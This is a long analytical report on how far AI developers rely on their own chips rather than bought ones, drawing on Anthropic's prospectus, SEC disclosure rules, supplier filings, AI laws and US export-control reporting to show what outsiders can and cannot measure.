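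Tesla's car chips have done better than Dojo. Epoch AI notes that Tesla's cars do most of their own inference on hardware the company designed. Every car Tesla sells needs one of these computers, so demand is guaranteed, whereas Dojo had to compete with Nvidia chips that Tesla could buy instead. In September 2025 Tesla had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, probably all or nearly all from Nvidia. Its in-house share therefore depends heavily on whether an assessor counts the chips in its cars.

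A company may cancel a chip even when its in-house line is successful. Tesla has scrapped AI4.5, the planned next chip for its cars, according to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. A cancellation is stronger evidence of dependence on suppliers when the company then buys another company's chips, as Tesla did after Dojo, than when it moves its engineers to its next in-house chip.

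Amazon bought an experienced team, Annapurna Labs, in 2015 or 2016 instead of building one, and had more than 500,000 of its second-generation Trainium chips in use by late 2025, according to Philpot and San Miguel. Anthropic, one of Amazon's most important customers, is a large and demanding user but could move some of its work to other companies' chips. Google's own model developers are a safer source of demand for Google's chips.

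Buying a team doesn't guarantee success. Jouppi and colleagues recall that Intel spent billions of dollars on two AI chip start-ups within four months of the first TPU's announcement in 2016, and later bought two more. Yet CEPA, a policy research centre, names AMD as Nvidia's only serious rival in graphics chips. Intel had to persuade other companies to buy its accelerators, while Amazon could install its own in data centres it already ran. An acquisition is therefore better evidence when the buyer already has plenty of work for the chip.

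### Export controls as a source of demand

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has asked what the point is of building a custom chip that isn't better than one you can buy. But export controls prevent Chinese developers from legally buying Nvidia's best chips, so even a much weaker design of their own may be worth having.

US export controls didn't start Alibaba's chip programme. Jouppi and colleagues list Alibaba and Amazon among the companies that began designing inference chips in response to the first TPU, with Microsoft following "eventually". If Microsoft started in 2019, Alibaba probably began earlier, at least three years before the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. The controls may have given Alibaba a stronger reason to continue and to use more of its own chips.

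Outsiders can't yet measure how far in-house chips have freed Chinese developers from their suppliers. Epoch AI treats all Chinese buyers as one group, which held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It counts only their Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so it leaves out any that Alibaba, Baidu or ByteDance designed for themselves. Smuggling also makes the total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

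The clearest change is in who sells the chips. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated performance, after Nvidia's official exports to China paused. A Chinese developer that buys from Huawei instead of Nvidia still has an in-house share of zero. Export controls can therefore reduce reliance on Nvidia without leading to more in-house chips.

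In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell its more advanced H200 in China. If large numbers arrive, an assessor can see whether Alibaba still orders its own chips when it has a better alternative. Continued orders would suggest that the programme no longer depends on export controls.

### Which features go with a high in-house share

Google has the oldest programme, the most chip generations and the highest in-house share. Amazon comes second on all three, and Microsoft third among the companies with a usable estimate. But three companies would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six, and the six cases are enough only for a comparison, not a statistical law. Older programmes have also had more generations, so the cases can't show whether age or the number of generations matters more.

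A company with plenty of in-house demand for one kind of computing may spend years making large numbers of chips for it and still have to buy chips for other work. Meta designed its many MTIA accelerators to rank adverts and posts, and in 2025 it was reportedly in talks with Google about using TPUs. Google's chips once did much the same work as Meta's, but its engineers later adapted the SparseCore, a part they had built for recommendation models, to help run Transformers.

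Use in training frontier models, the most capable ones, fits the pattern better. Google trains Gemini on TPUs and Anthropic trains Claude partly on Trainium, while Microsoft and Meta, whose in-house shares are much lower, mostly use their chips for other work. This is partly because a chip that only runs inference cannot raise a developer's in-house share above 50% if half of its computing goes to training. A high share may also encourage training use, since a company with millions of its own chips has good reason to train on them.

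Sales to outsiders also accompany a high share, but they come late. Google used TPUs internally for about three years before it rented them to cloud customers in 2018. It first recorded revenue from selling them directly in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans to unveil next-gen AI chip in September*. Outside customers confirm that a chip works well for other people's models, but a young programme's lack of them is weak evidence because such sales take years. Microsoft's talks with Anthropic will be stronger evidence if they end in a signed contract.

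Once a company sells its chips, an outsider can no longer count every chip it makes as part of its own fleet. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to take about 600,000 of Google's TPUs in 2026, or 10% to 20% of that year's production. Counting them as part of Google's fleet would overstate Google's computing power.

Secret failures are a bigger problem for the comparison than the small number of cases. A company that gave up before announcing a chip doesn't appear in the table. One of the six programmes in the table closed, and it later restarted. If four other companies had tried in secret and given up, the closure rate would be five in ten instead of one in six. Nobody knows how many such companies there are, so an assessor should assume that the table understates the closure rate.

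### What experienced staff can and can't bring

A new developer can start further along than Google did in 2013. All three people who presented OpenAI's Jalapeño chip are named on the 2017 TPU paper. Broadcom also brings what it learned from years of work on TPUs and supplies ready-made parts such as high-speed data links. Anyone who judges OpenAI by the record of beginners will therefore be too pessimistic about its first chip. OpenAI took about two years from the start of its programme to its first announcement, while Microsoft took about four.

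The older programmes are a better guide to what comes next. Hired engineers know how to design an accelerator, but not what the developer's models will look like when the chip arrives two or three years later. Microsoft had experienced managers and still designed Maia 100 for the wrong workloads. A newcomer has to learn how much flexibility to build in, and its chip designers and model developers have to learn to agree on features before it is too late to change them.

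A newcomer also has to learn how its own chips fail. Some faulty chips give wrong answers without any error message and can spoil a training run before anyone notices. Google's Ironwood repeats a random sample of its calculations to catch these faults, and Jouppi and colleagues report that the check has found defective chips that passed every other test. Former Google engineers can bring the method to a newcomer, but they can't know a new chip's faults until thousands of copies have run for months.

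Installation takes practice too. Google couldn't use a TPU v3 system until all 1,024 chips and every cable were installed and tested, so one late part delayed the whole system. From the fourth generation, it could use each group of 64 chips as soon as that group was ready. OpenAI plans to install Jalapeño in groups of 2,048 chips and has yet to show how well it copes with late or broken parts at that scale.

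An assessor can therefore expect an experienced newcomer to produce its first chip faster than Microsoft did, but shouldn't assume that its in-house share will rise faster too. Better evidence of a rising share would be a second generation that arrives on time and runs several different models in more than one data centre. Even then, a shortage of manufacturing capacity could hold the developer back. Microsoft was still negotiating with TSMC for capacity seven years after starting its chip programme.

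## What company accounts and filings reveal

Much of the evidence so far about teams, budgets and delays came from unnamed sources or from the companies' own publicity. Companies that sell shares to the American public must file accounts and reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue them if those documents mislead, so a figure in a filing deserves more trust than a leaked one. But the rules exist to protect investors, and a company can follow all of them without disclosing how many chips of its own design it runs.

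### What securities law requires

| Duty | What the company must disclose | What outsiders can learn about chips |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | The main dangers to an investment | Which suppliers the company fears losing |
| Commitments | Large purchases and leases it has signed | Future spending, sometimes by supplier |
| Material contracts | The text of contracts it depends on | Financing terms, exit rights |
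| Large customers | Sales to each customer above 10% of revenue | How much a supplier relies on a few buyers |
| Research spending | One total per period | Almost nothing about a single chip |
| Employees | Company-wide headcount | Almost nothing about a single team |

Most of these duties cover only material facts. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Accountants often start with a threshold of 5% of profit or another key figure, but SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone.

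The same chip can therefore be material at one company and immaterial at another. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $49.3 billion of research and development spending for 2024. An ambitious chip design costing $500 million would have been about 1% of that, even if Alphabet had paid for it all in one year. A start-up with the same chip as its only product would have to describe it at length. Securities law thus requires the least disclosure about chip programmes at the largest companies, which are the most able to replace their suppliers.

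A company also doesn't have to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless the company depends heavily on it. When it does file a contract, it can redact terms that it treats as private and considers immaterial. Since 2019 companies have been able to do this without asking the SEC first, although the SEC's staff can still demand the full text.

A listed company normally has four business days to report an important new contract outside its ordinary business. If it is large, it has 40 days after a quarter ends to publish its quarterly results and 60 days after its financial year ends to publish its annual results. A company preparing to list can keep its draft prospectus confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft, but outsiders couldn't read a prospectus until 26 October.

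### What Anthropic disclosed about its own chip

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is a good test of these rules because the company has a young chip programme and very large contracts for other companies' chips. According to the cover, the information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic filed amendments on 2, 10 and 17 November, so anyone citing the prospectus needs to give the version's date.

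Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's filing gives no percentages for its four chip families (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD) and no capacities in gigawatts. None of the nine large supply deals it lists from the filing is for a chip Anthropic designed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists no contract to design or manufacture an Anthropic chip among the 33 documents attached to the filing.

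The lack of a chip contract in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that none exists. A $500 million design contract would be less than 0.1% of the commitments Anthropic has disclosed, so its lawyers could reasonably have considered it immaterial. The smallest supply deal that Tom's Hardware lists is worth about $20 billion. The prospectus mentions other deals without describing them, and these could include even a production order worth several billion dollars.

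Outsiders learned more about the programme from journalists and a job advertisement. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* that the project was at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design. On 5 August the company first publicly confirmed that it was building a chip team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. The advertisement offered $320,000 to $485,000 for engineers who had already "shipped silicon". A spokesperson told Business Insider that Anthropic would design the chip together with its future models, SiliconANGLE reports. All of this was public at least 82 days before the prospectus.

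The reported team size of 15 also came from the press. The headcount Anthropic gives investors covers the whole company and was about 5,300 at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Fifteen people would be 0.3% of that. If the chip team grew to 150, the total would rise by only 2.5%, which nobody could detect at a company whose headcount grew by about 170% in a year.

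### What it disclosed about its suppliers

Anthropic was much more open about the companies it depends on. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its dependence on TSMC and on chip manufacturing in Taiwan as a significant vulnerability, and listed natural disasters, tension with China, power-grid failures and trade restrictions as possible causes of a disruption. The filing's list of risks takes up 93 pages, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The warning therefore doesn't show how likely a disruption is, but it does confirm that Anthropic relies on TSMC as its foundry. TSMC makes the main processors for all four chip families, so having four sellers doesn't protect Anthropic against losing that foundry.

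Anthropic also named Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom as companies it relies on for computing. The three cloud providers compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also describes Anthropic's response, a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partner companies find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment inside them. The plan reduces Anthropic's reliance on these cloud providers but does not by itself change who designs or makes the chips.

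The amounts that Tom's Hardware collected from the October version allow a rough split by chip family:

| Chip family | Deals | Stated amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Broadcom, Google, later TPU providers | $401–426 billion | 51–53% |
| Nvidia's chips | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | $251 billion | 31–32% |
| Amazon's chips, including Trainium | Amazon | $110 billion | About 14% |
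| AMD's chips | AMD | $20 billion | 2–3% |

These shares don't measure computing power. Some of the amounts are minimum payments, others are upper limits, and the amount for later TPU providers is an estimate. Cloud contracts also cover electricity, buildings and staff. Amazon can supply chips other than Trainium, and the AMD agreement sets no fixed dollar amount.

The contracts also run for very different periods. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's figure of about $3.1 billion a month for SpaceXAI once all the capacity is available, or $37 billion a year. Amazon's $110 billion is spread over ten years, or $11 billion a year on average. SpaceXAI is about 15% of the table's total but 36% of the $103 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates the five largest deals will cost each year. Anthropic will therefore probably rely more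 on Nvidia's chips in 2027 than the table suggests.

Short-term rentals make it even harder to judge how much a developer currently relies on its suppliers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives $18.8 billion for all computing and infrastructure over nine months, and Tom's Hardware gives $8.95 billion for the first six. Anthropic therefore spent about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, about half of it on short-term computing. Anthropic says short-term computing costs significantly more than long-term computing, so that half of the spending bought less than half of the capacity. A list of Anthropic's long-term commitments may not reveal whose chips it rented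 short-term.

The long-term commitments limit what an in-house chip could achieve. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. If its own chips arrived in 2028, they would mostly add to that capacity instead of replacing it, because Anthropic would save little by leaving rented chips idle. Its own chips could more easily replace the Nvidia capacity from SpaceXAI, because that contract is easier to cancel.

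### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $450 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they count different things at different times.

| Version | Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, before 26 October | About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements | Wall Street Journal |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts plus $125–150 billion of later capacity | Forlini |
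| 26 October | $782–807 billion | All named deals, including upper limits and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed by 30 September or since | Rijo |
| 10 November | Nearly $901 billion | Updated commitments | The Business Times |

The lowest figure comes from a draft that the Wall Street Journal saw before publication. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reproduces the draft's main numbers, including $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. The 26 October version lists $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion. Rijo reports that the Google figure had reached $121.3 billion a week later.

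Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025. That date can't be right if the figure includes the large deals in the prospectus, because Anthropic reached its agreement with Amazon in April 2026 and those with SpaceXAI from May onwards. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at only about $55 billion at the end of 2025, although that excludes equipment leases. The $417 billion may instead be the total for contracts signed after that date.

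Forlini and Tom's Hardware also differ by $36 billion on five-year equipment leases. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent, while Tom's Hardware reports $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which an investment site compiled from public reports before the prospectus came out, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Forlini's figure may leave out this earlier lease, though the match could be a coincidence.

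Anthropic left its total blank in October, so the $782–807 billion is Tom's Hardware's sum. The official $895.4 billion is larger partly because the Google commitment grew by $6.8 billion, and it also seems to include other kinds of contract. None of the deals Tom's Hardware lists runs past 2036, but Anthropic's commitments extend to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Twenty-year data-centre leases would explain the later date.

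The Google increase leaves between $82 billion and $107 billion unexplained. The official total may also leave out the later TPU capacity, for which payments depend on what the suppliers deliver. If so, the unexplained amount could be as high as $230 billion.

An assessor who needs one figure for Anthropic's obligations should use the official total, which The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* updates to nearly $901 billion. Tom's Hardware's list is better for comparing suppliers. Neither total is a good guide to what Anthropic owes in the next year or two, since CNN Chile reports that only $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, and about half by the end of 2030.

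### What the contracts add

The contracts attached to the prospectus show how Anthropic pays for chips it couldn't otherwise afford so soon. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes it a quarterly fee. Rijo explains that, under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, for up to $42 billion of those fees. Broadcom provides no cash under this agreement, only equipment for which it is paid later.

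The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.9 billion at 13%.

Anthropic thus depends on Broadcom, which designs the TPU with Google, leases Anthropic the equipment, and lends it money. If the notes cover the $161.2 billion of leases in the prospectus, Broadcom could be financing about a quarter of the rent. Anthropic would still owe that debt if it developed its own chip with a different design partner. Press accounts also use the $42 billion figure for debt that Broadcom would partly guarantee, but in the contract Rijo describes, Broadcom is the lender.

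Anthropic blacked out several figures that an assessor would want, including the price per pod, which is a group of linked chips, and the units of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding. It also withheld the revenue targets attached to Google's money. With the price, an outsider could estimate the number of chips directly:

Number of chips = total rent ÷ price per pod × chips per pod

By redacting the price, Anthropic is claiming that the price isn't material to investors, but a regulator trying to count chips would find it more useful than most of the prospectus.

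Outsiders can sometimes work around a redaction. Campbell and Pau, in The Information, describe a $35 billion chip order for one gigawatt of Anthropic's computing capacity. At that price, the $161.2 billion of leases would pay for about 4.6 gigawatts. Broadcom had separately disclosed about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity for Anthropic from 2027, and the one-gigawatt order brings the total to about 4.5. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the leases cover exactly this equipment or that later chips cost the same.

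### How established companies report their chips

Alphabet has designed chips for far longer than Anthropic, but its annual report is no more useful here. The 2024 report describes TPUs as part of the infrastructure that Google offers its cloud customers, but gives no separate figure for their cost. That cost is included in two totals, $49.3 billion of research and development and $52.5 billion of capital spending, which also cover everything from search to buildings. Amazon reports a single expense line, "technology and infrastructure", which combines research with the cost of running its data centres.

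An outsider can't calculate Google's in-house share from the totals in Alphabet's accounts, so Epoch AI started from Broadcom's revenue instead. Disclosure should improve as Google sells more TPUs to other companies, because investors want to follow that revenue separately. But the chips Google keeps matter most for its own independence, and Alphabet can combine their cost with many others and has no similar reason to report them.

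A developer's computing can also become public through another company's share sale. SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its prospectus before Anthropic did. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the SpaceX prospectus confirmed a contract under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 graphics chips, drawing over 300 megawatts. These figures were badly out of date by October, when the two companies had extended the deal so far that the monthly payment was due to reach about $3.1 billion.

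PitchBook responded to this contract by raising Anthropic's score for "compute independence" from 5 to 8, because a fixed cost is easier to analyse than a changing market price. It acknowledged that the supplier is a direct competitor and can end the deal at short notice. An investor might want a score like that, but it is misleading for compute governance because Anthropic had become more dependent on SpaceX, and through SpaceX on Nvidia.

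### Reading the programme from the supplier's side

Suppliers often disclose more than their customers because a single chip contract can be a large part of a supplier's business. In April 2026 Anthropic, Google and Broadcom expanded their TPU agreement. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts" of capacity. Broadcom told the SEC that the capacity was about 3.5 gigawatts and that the expansion depended on Anthropic's continued commercial success, according to The Next Web (2026). Broadcom also disclosed a deal to assure Google's supply until 2031, the Miami Herald reports. This deal is direct evidence that Google, despite its experience, expects to need a design partner for years.

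Broadcom gave no dollar amount for the Anthropic deal. Analysts at the bank Mizuho, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that Anthropic would bring Broadcom $21 billion of revenue in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. Outsiders had to rely on such estimates until Anthropic published its lease figure more than six months later.

Broadcom's total AI chip revenue is easier to find but harder to interpret. The company expects $58 billion this year, and its chief executive expects that to roughly double in each of the next two years. The Daily Upside reports that Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028. Fast growth in custom-chip revenue doesn't necessarily mean that developers are replacing merchant chips with their own. Anthropic is buying chips that Google designed, so about half of that capacity would add nothing to the buyer's in-house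 share.

The revenue is also too small for the gigawatts at the earlier order's price of $35 billion per gigawatt. If the $58 billion doubles to $116 billion next year, the two years total $174 billion, which would pay for about five gigawatts at that price, far short of 32. Broadcom may receive much less per gigawatt when a customer buys the servers or memory elsewhere, or the 32 gigawatts may include equipment it will deliver and bill for later. An assessor should convert gigawatts into dollars only for orders that clearly cover the same equipment.

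The accounting rule on large customers offers a partial check. A company must report how much revenue it receives from each customer that accounts for more than 10% of its sales, but it doesn't have to name the customer. The invoiced customer may also not be the company that uses the chips. In the lease deal that Augment describes, Apollo and Blackstone raised money for a company created only to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom could record that company, a server assembler or Google as its customer.

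Suppliers can also leave out their own part in a deal. Campbell and Pau found that Broadcom was providing a financial backstop for the $35 billion chip order, a role the public announcement hadn't explained. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought private investors were carrying the risk.

Foundries and memory makers report even less about individual developers. TSMC publishes its revenue every month and breaks it down each quarter by manufacturing process and broad use, but Nvidia's chips, TPUs and Jalapeño all count as high-performance computing. TSMC's annual report identifies its largest customers only by letter. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron discuss sales of high-bandwidth memory in their quarterly results but don't give a full list of buyers. These reports can show that TSMC or the memory makers are short of capacity, which affects every in-house programme, but they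 rarely show which developers are getting the available capacity.

Taiwan-listed chip design firms publish the earliest official figures in the supply chain because they must report each month's revenue by the 10th of the following month. An outsider can therefore see a change at MediaTek, Alchip or Global Unichip weeks before Broadcom or Marvell publishes quarterly results. The figures are less useful when a firm has large sales of other products. If MediaTek, which also sells phone chips, had monthly revenue of 50 billion Taiwan dollars, a new accelerator that brought in 2 billion would add 4%, which a slightly better month for phone chips could also explain. The same order would add 50% at a firm that made only custom chips and earned 4 billion a month. Even then, a one-month rise could come from a design fee or a single large delivery, so several months of growth are better evidence of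 production.

Suppliers' investments in a developer are weak evidence that it is building its own chip. The Business Times reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. An in-house chip would need a foundry and memory, which TSMC and Micron could supply, but both companies already profit from the outside chips that Anthropic uses, and that is enough to explain their interest. Samsung's absence from the list doesn't rule out the reported manufacturing talks.

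### How analysts named the wrong customer

Unnamed customers are hard to identify. When Broadcom told investors on 4 September 2025 about a $10 billion order from a customer it didn't name, market watchers wrongly linked the order to OpenAI. OpenAI seemed to fit because Reuters had already reported that it was designing a chip with Broadcom for production in 2026.

The 10-gigawatt plan that OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October made it seem more likely that OpenAI was Broadcom's unnamed $10 billion customer. But Charlie Kawwas, a Broadcom executive, said at the time that it was not. It took three months and a statement from Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, in December for outsiders to learn that the customer was Anthropic.

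The $10 billion order for custom chips that Broadcom disclosed came from Anthropic, which was buying Google's TPUs. Market watchers had assumed that whoever ordered custom chips must also have designed them. There was also reason to doubt that the buyer was OpenAI, because its chip had probably not reached tape-out when Broadcom disclosed the order, and placing a production order that large for an unfinished first chip would be a big risk.

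The mistake seems to have persisted after the correction. Months after Tan named Anthropic as the customer, Tom's Hardware still described Broadcom's work with OpenAI as a $10 billion programme, apparently combining the order with the 10-gigawatt plan. An assessor who found that figure there and the TPU order elsewhere could count the same $10 billion twice, once for OpenAI and once for Anthropic.

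Broadcom's customer counts can also mislead, because a custom-chip customer may be designing its own chip or, like Anthropic, buying someone else's. In April 2026 The Next Web mentioned a fifth such customer that Broadcom had not named. Until that customer announces a chip or Broadcom names it, an assessor should record it as unknown and leave its order out of any developer's in-house share.

### Which filing to check

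In the table, the delay runs from the event, or from the end of the reporting period, until outsiders can read about it.

| Fact wanted | Filing that shows it | Delay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer has a chip programme | Prospectus or annual report, if material | Months to years | A description in words, or nothing |
| Size of the chip team | None; filings give company-wide headcount | Up to a year | Too coarse to use |
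| Cost of designing a chip | Quarterly or annual accounts | About 40 to 60 days | One total for all research |
| Commitments to each supplier | Prospectus or notes to the accounts | Weeks to about seven months | Dollars, but minimums and upper limits mixed |
| Price per chip | Contract attached to a filing | Weeks to about seven months | Often blacked out |
| Capacity ordered | Supplier's report of a new contract | Four business days if the rule applies | Gigawatts, usually without a price |
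| Reliance on a foundry | Risk factors | Up to a year | A name, but no share |
| A design partner's custom-chip sales | Quarterly accounts, or monthly revenue in Taiwan | 10 to 60 days | A total for many customers or products |
| Who a large customer is | Supplier's accounts or later statements | Three months in Anthropic's case | Often no name, and the buyer may not be the designer |
| In-house share | None | Not applicable | Outsiders must estimate it |

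## What AI laws, export controls and reporting rules would reveal

Governments can require companies to report facts that investors never see. For a chip programme, six facts matter most: the size of the team, the design budget, the tape-outs, the number of chips produced, the suppliers and the in-house share. AI laws reveal almost none of these. Export controls reveal more, although they are meant to keep chips out of China. Most of the information goes to a single government office that must keep it confidential, so officials there may have figures that outsiders have to estimate.

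### Training totals in AI laws

AI laws use computing power mainly to decide which developers they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

A regulator who knows only the total number of operations in a training run can't tell a developer that trains entirely on Nvidia's chips from one that uses none. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A fleet of 200,000 in-house chips, each half as fast, would reach the same total in the same time.

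The EU act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, the computing resources and time used to train it, and its energy consumption. The list doesn't cover chip teams, design budgets, tape-outs or chip orders.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, comes closer. Developers use its documentation form to report training time in hardware days, and the form's example counts the days separately for two named Nvidia chips. A developer that followed the example would have to name its own chips too. If it reported 3 million days on Nvidia chips and 1 million on equally fast chips of its own, its in-house share for that training run would be 25%. But the form wouldn't show which chips serve users, so an inference chip like Jalapeño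 could replace a large part of a developer's Nvidia fleet without changing that share. Meta, which has one of the older in-house programmes, declined to sign the code.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a developer to say who designed its chips. A computing threshold doesn't identify the model or designer of the hardware, so a reader checking another state law, such as Illinois' SB 315, would need to find a duty to report one or the other.

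### What foundries report to the US government

The most detailed official records of chip production come from a rule against smuggling, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025). The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had found that customers could misstate a chip's performance to a foundry or order it through a shell company. Foundries must therefore presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled data-centre chip.

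A foundry can overcome the presumption if the bureau has vetted the designer and publicly listed it as approved, or if the designer is "authorized", meaning it is based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, has no parent company in China or another restricted country, and agrees to supply information for the foundry to pass on. For some customers, the foundry or an approved packager can instead attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Large accelerators exceed this limit. The rule estimates the count by multiplying the chip's area by the process's transistor density. At an illustrative 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a nearly reticle-sized chip of 800 square millimetres has 80 billion.

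Foundries must file quarterly reports on their sales to authorized designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743* lists what each report must contain, including the designer's name, its products and the number of controlled chips the foundry sold it that quarter. That number is close to the production count that outside assessors lack. The foundry also attaches a vetting form for checking whether the customer is genuine. The form includes, for example, a question about whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination, but none about engineers or budgets.

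Foundries don't have to report on approved designers. The first approved list included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, as well as the design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. The exemption makes sense for a rule against smuggling, since these companies are unlikely to pass chips to China. But it means the reports leave out the American developers with the longest-running in-house programmes.

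OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the first list of approved chip designers, and Anthropic was still missing from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740—Approved Integrated Circuit Designers* in May 2025. The bureau may have added either company since then. The current list is worth checking because an applicant must already have worked on chips or have "credible plans" to do so. Anthropic's appearance on it would be official evidence that the company's chip project had gone beyond a few job advertisements. Its absence would prove little, since a developer may not need approval if its design partner counts as the designer.

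OpenAI and Broadcom shared the work on Jalapeño, so it isn't clear which of them counts as its designer. If TSMC treats Broadcom as both designer and customer, TSMC has no quarterly report to file. If it treats OpenAI as an authorized designer and sells to OpenAI directly, it would report the product's name and the number of chips to the bureau. Which case applies depends on contracts that outsiders haven't seen.

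Even then, the bureau would have learned about the chip late. The first Jalapeño samples came back from the foundry in May 2026. If TSMC counted them as sales, they belonged in the report for May to July, which was due at the end of August, after OpenAI had announced the chip in June. The tape-out the previous autumn wouldn't have appeared, because the reports cover chips sold, not designs received. They also cover only exports and transfers abroad, so they may omit a chip that TSMC makes in Arizona for an American data centre.

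The reports could soon cover fewer designers, because foundries no longer have to report a designer's chips once it is approved. Authorized status was meant to be temporary, and designers that want to keep it must apply for approval. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from 13 April to 31 December. A company that applies on the last day keeps its authorized status for 180 days, until late June 2027. The bureau expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

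The November 2026 export rule makes it harder for a chip designer to stay unknown to the US government. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foundry now needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this affects Israeli designers immediately, because companies based in Israel can't be authorized. An Israeli start-up with a new accelerator must therefore get approval or have its foundry apply for a licence, and either way BIS learns that the project exists.

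### Shipment reports and export licences

The same rule created a second set of reports, which come closer to showing an in-house share. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to Katten, recipients with American headquarters are exempt only if the shipments are reported monthly. National Law Review says each report lists the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date.

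Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Because the reports give both TPP and quantity, an official could calculate the in-house share directly from them. Suppose a developer sends 20,000 H100s and 10,000 of its own chips, with a TPP of 20,000 each, to data centres in Malaysia. The H100s total 316 million TPP and the developer's own chips 200 million, so its in-house share of these shipments is 39%.

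That figure could be far from the developer's overall share. It leaves out the chips already in Malaysia and everything in the United States, where the developer might keep most of its Nvidia chips. Some shipments may also be going to a server factory rather than a data centre, so an official would have to avoid counting the same chip twice. Still, this is the only regular report described here that combines the product, its performance and the quantity, and it is due on the first business day of the following month.

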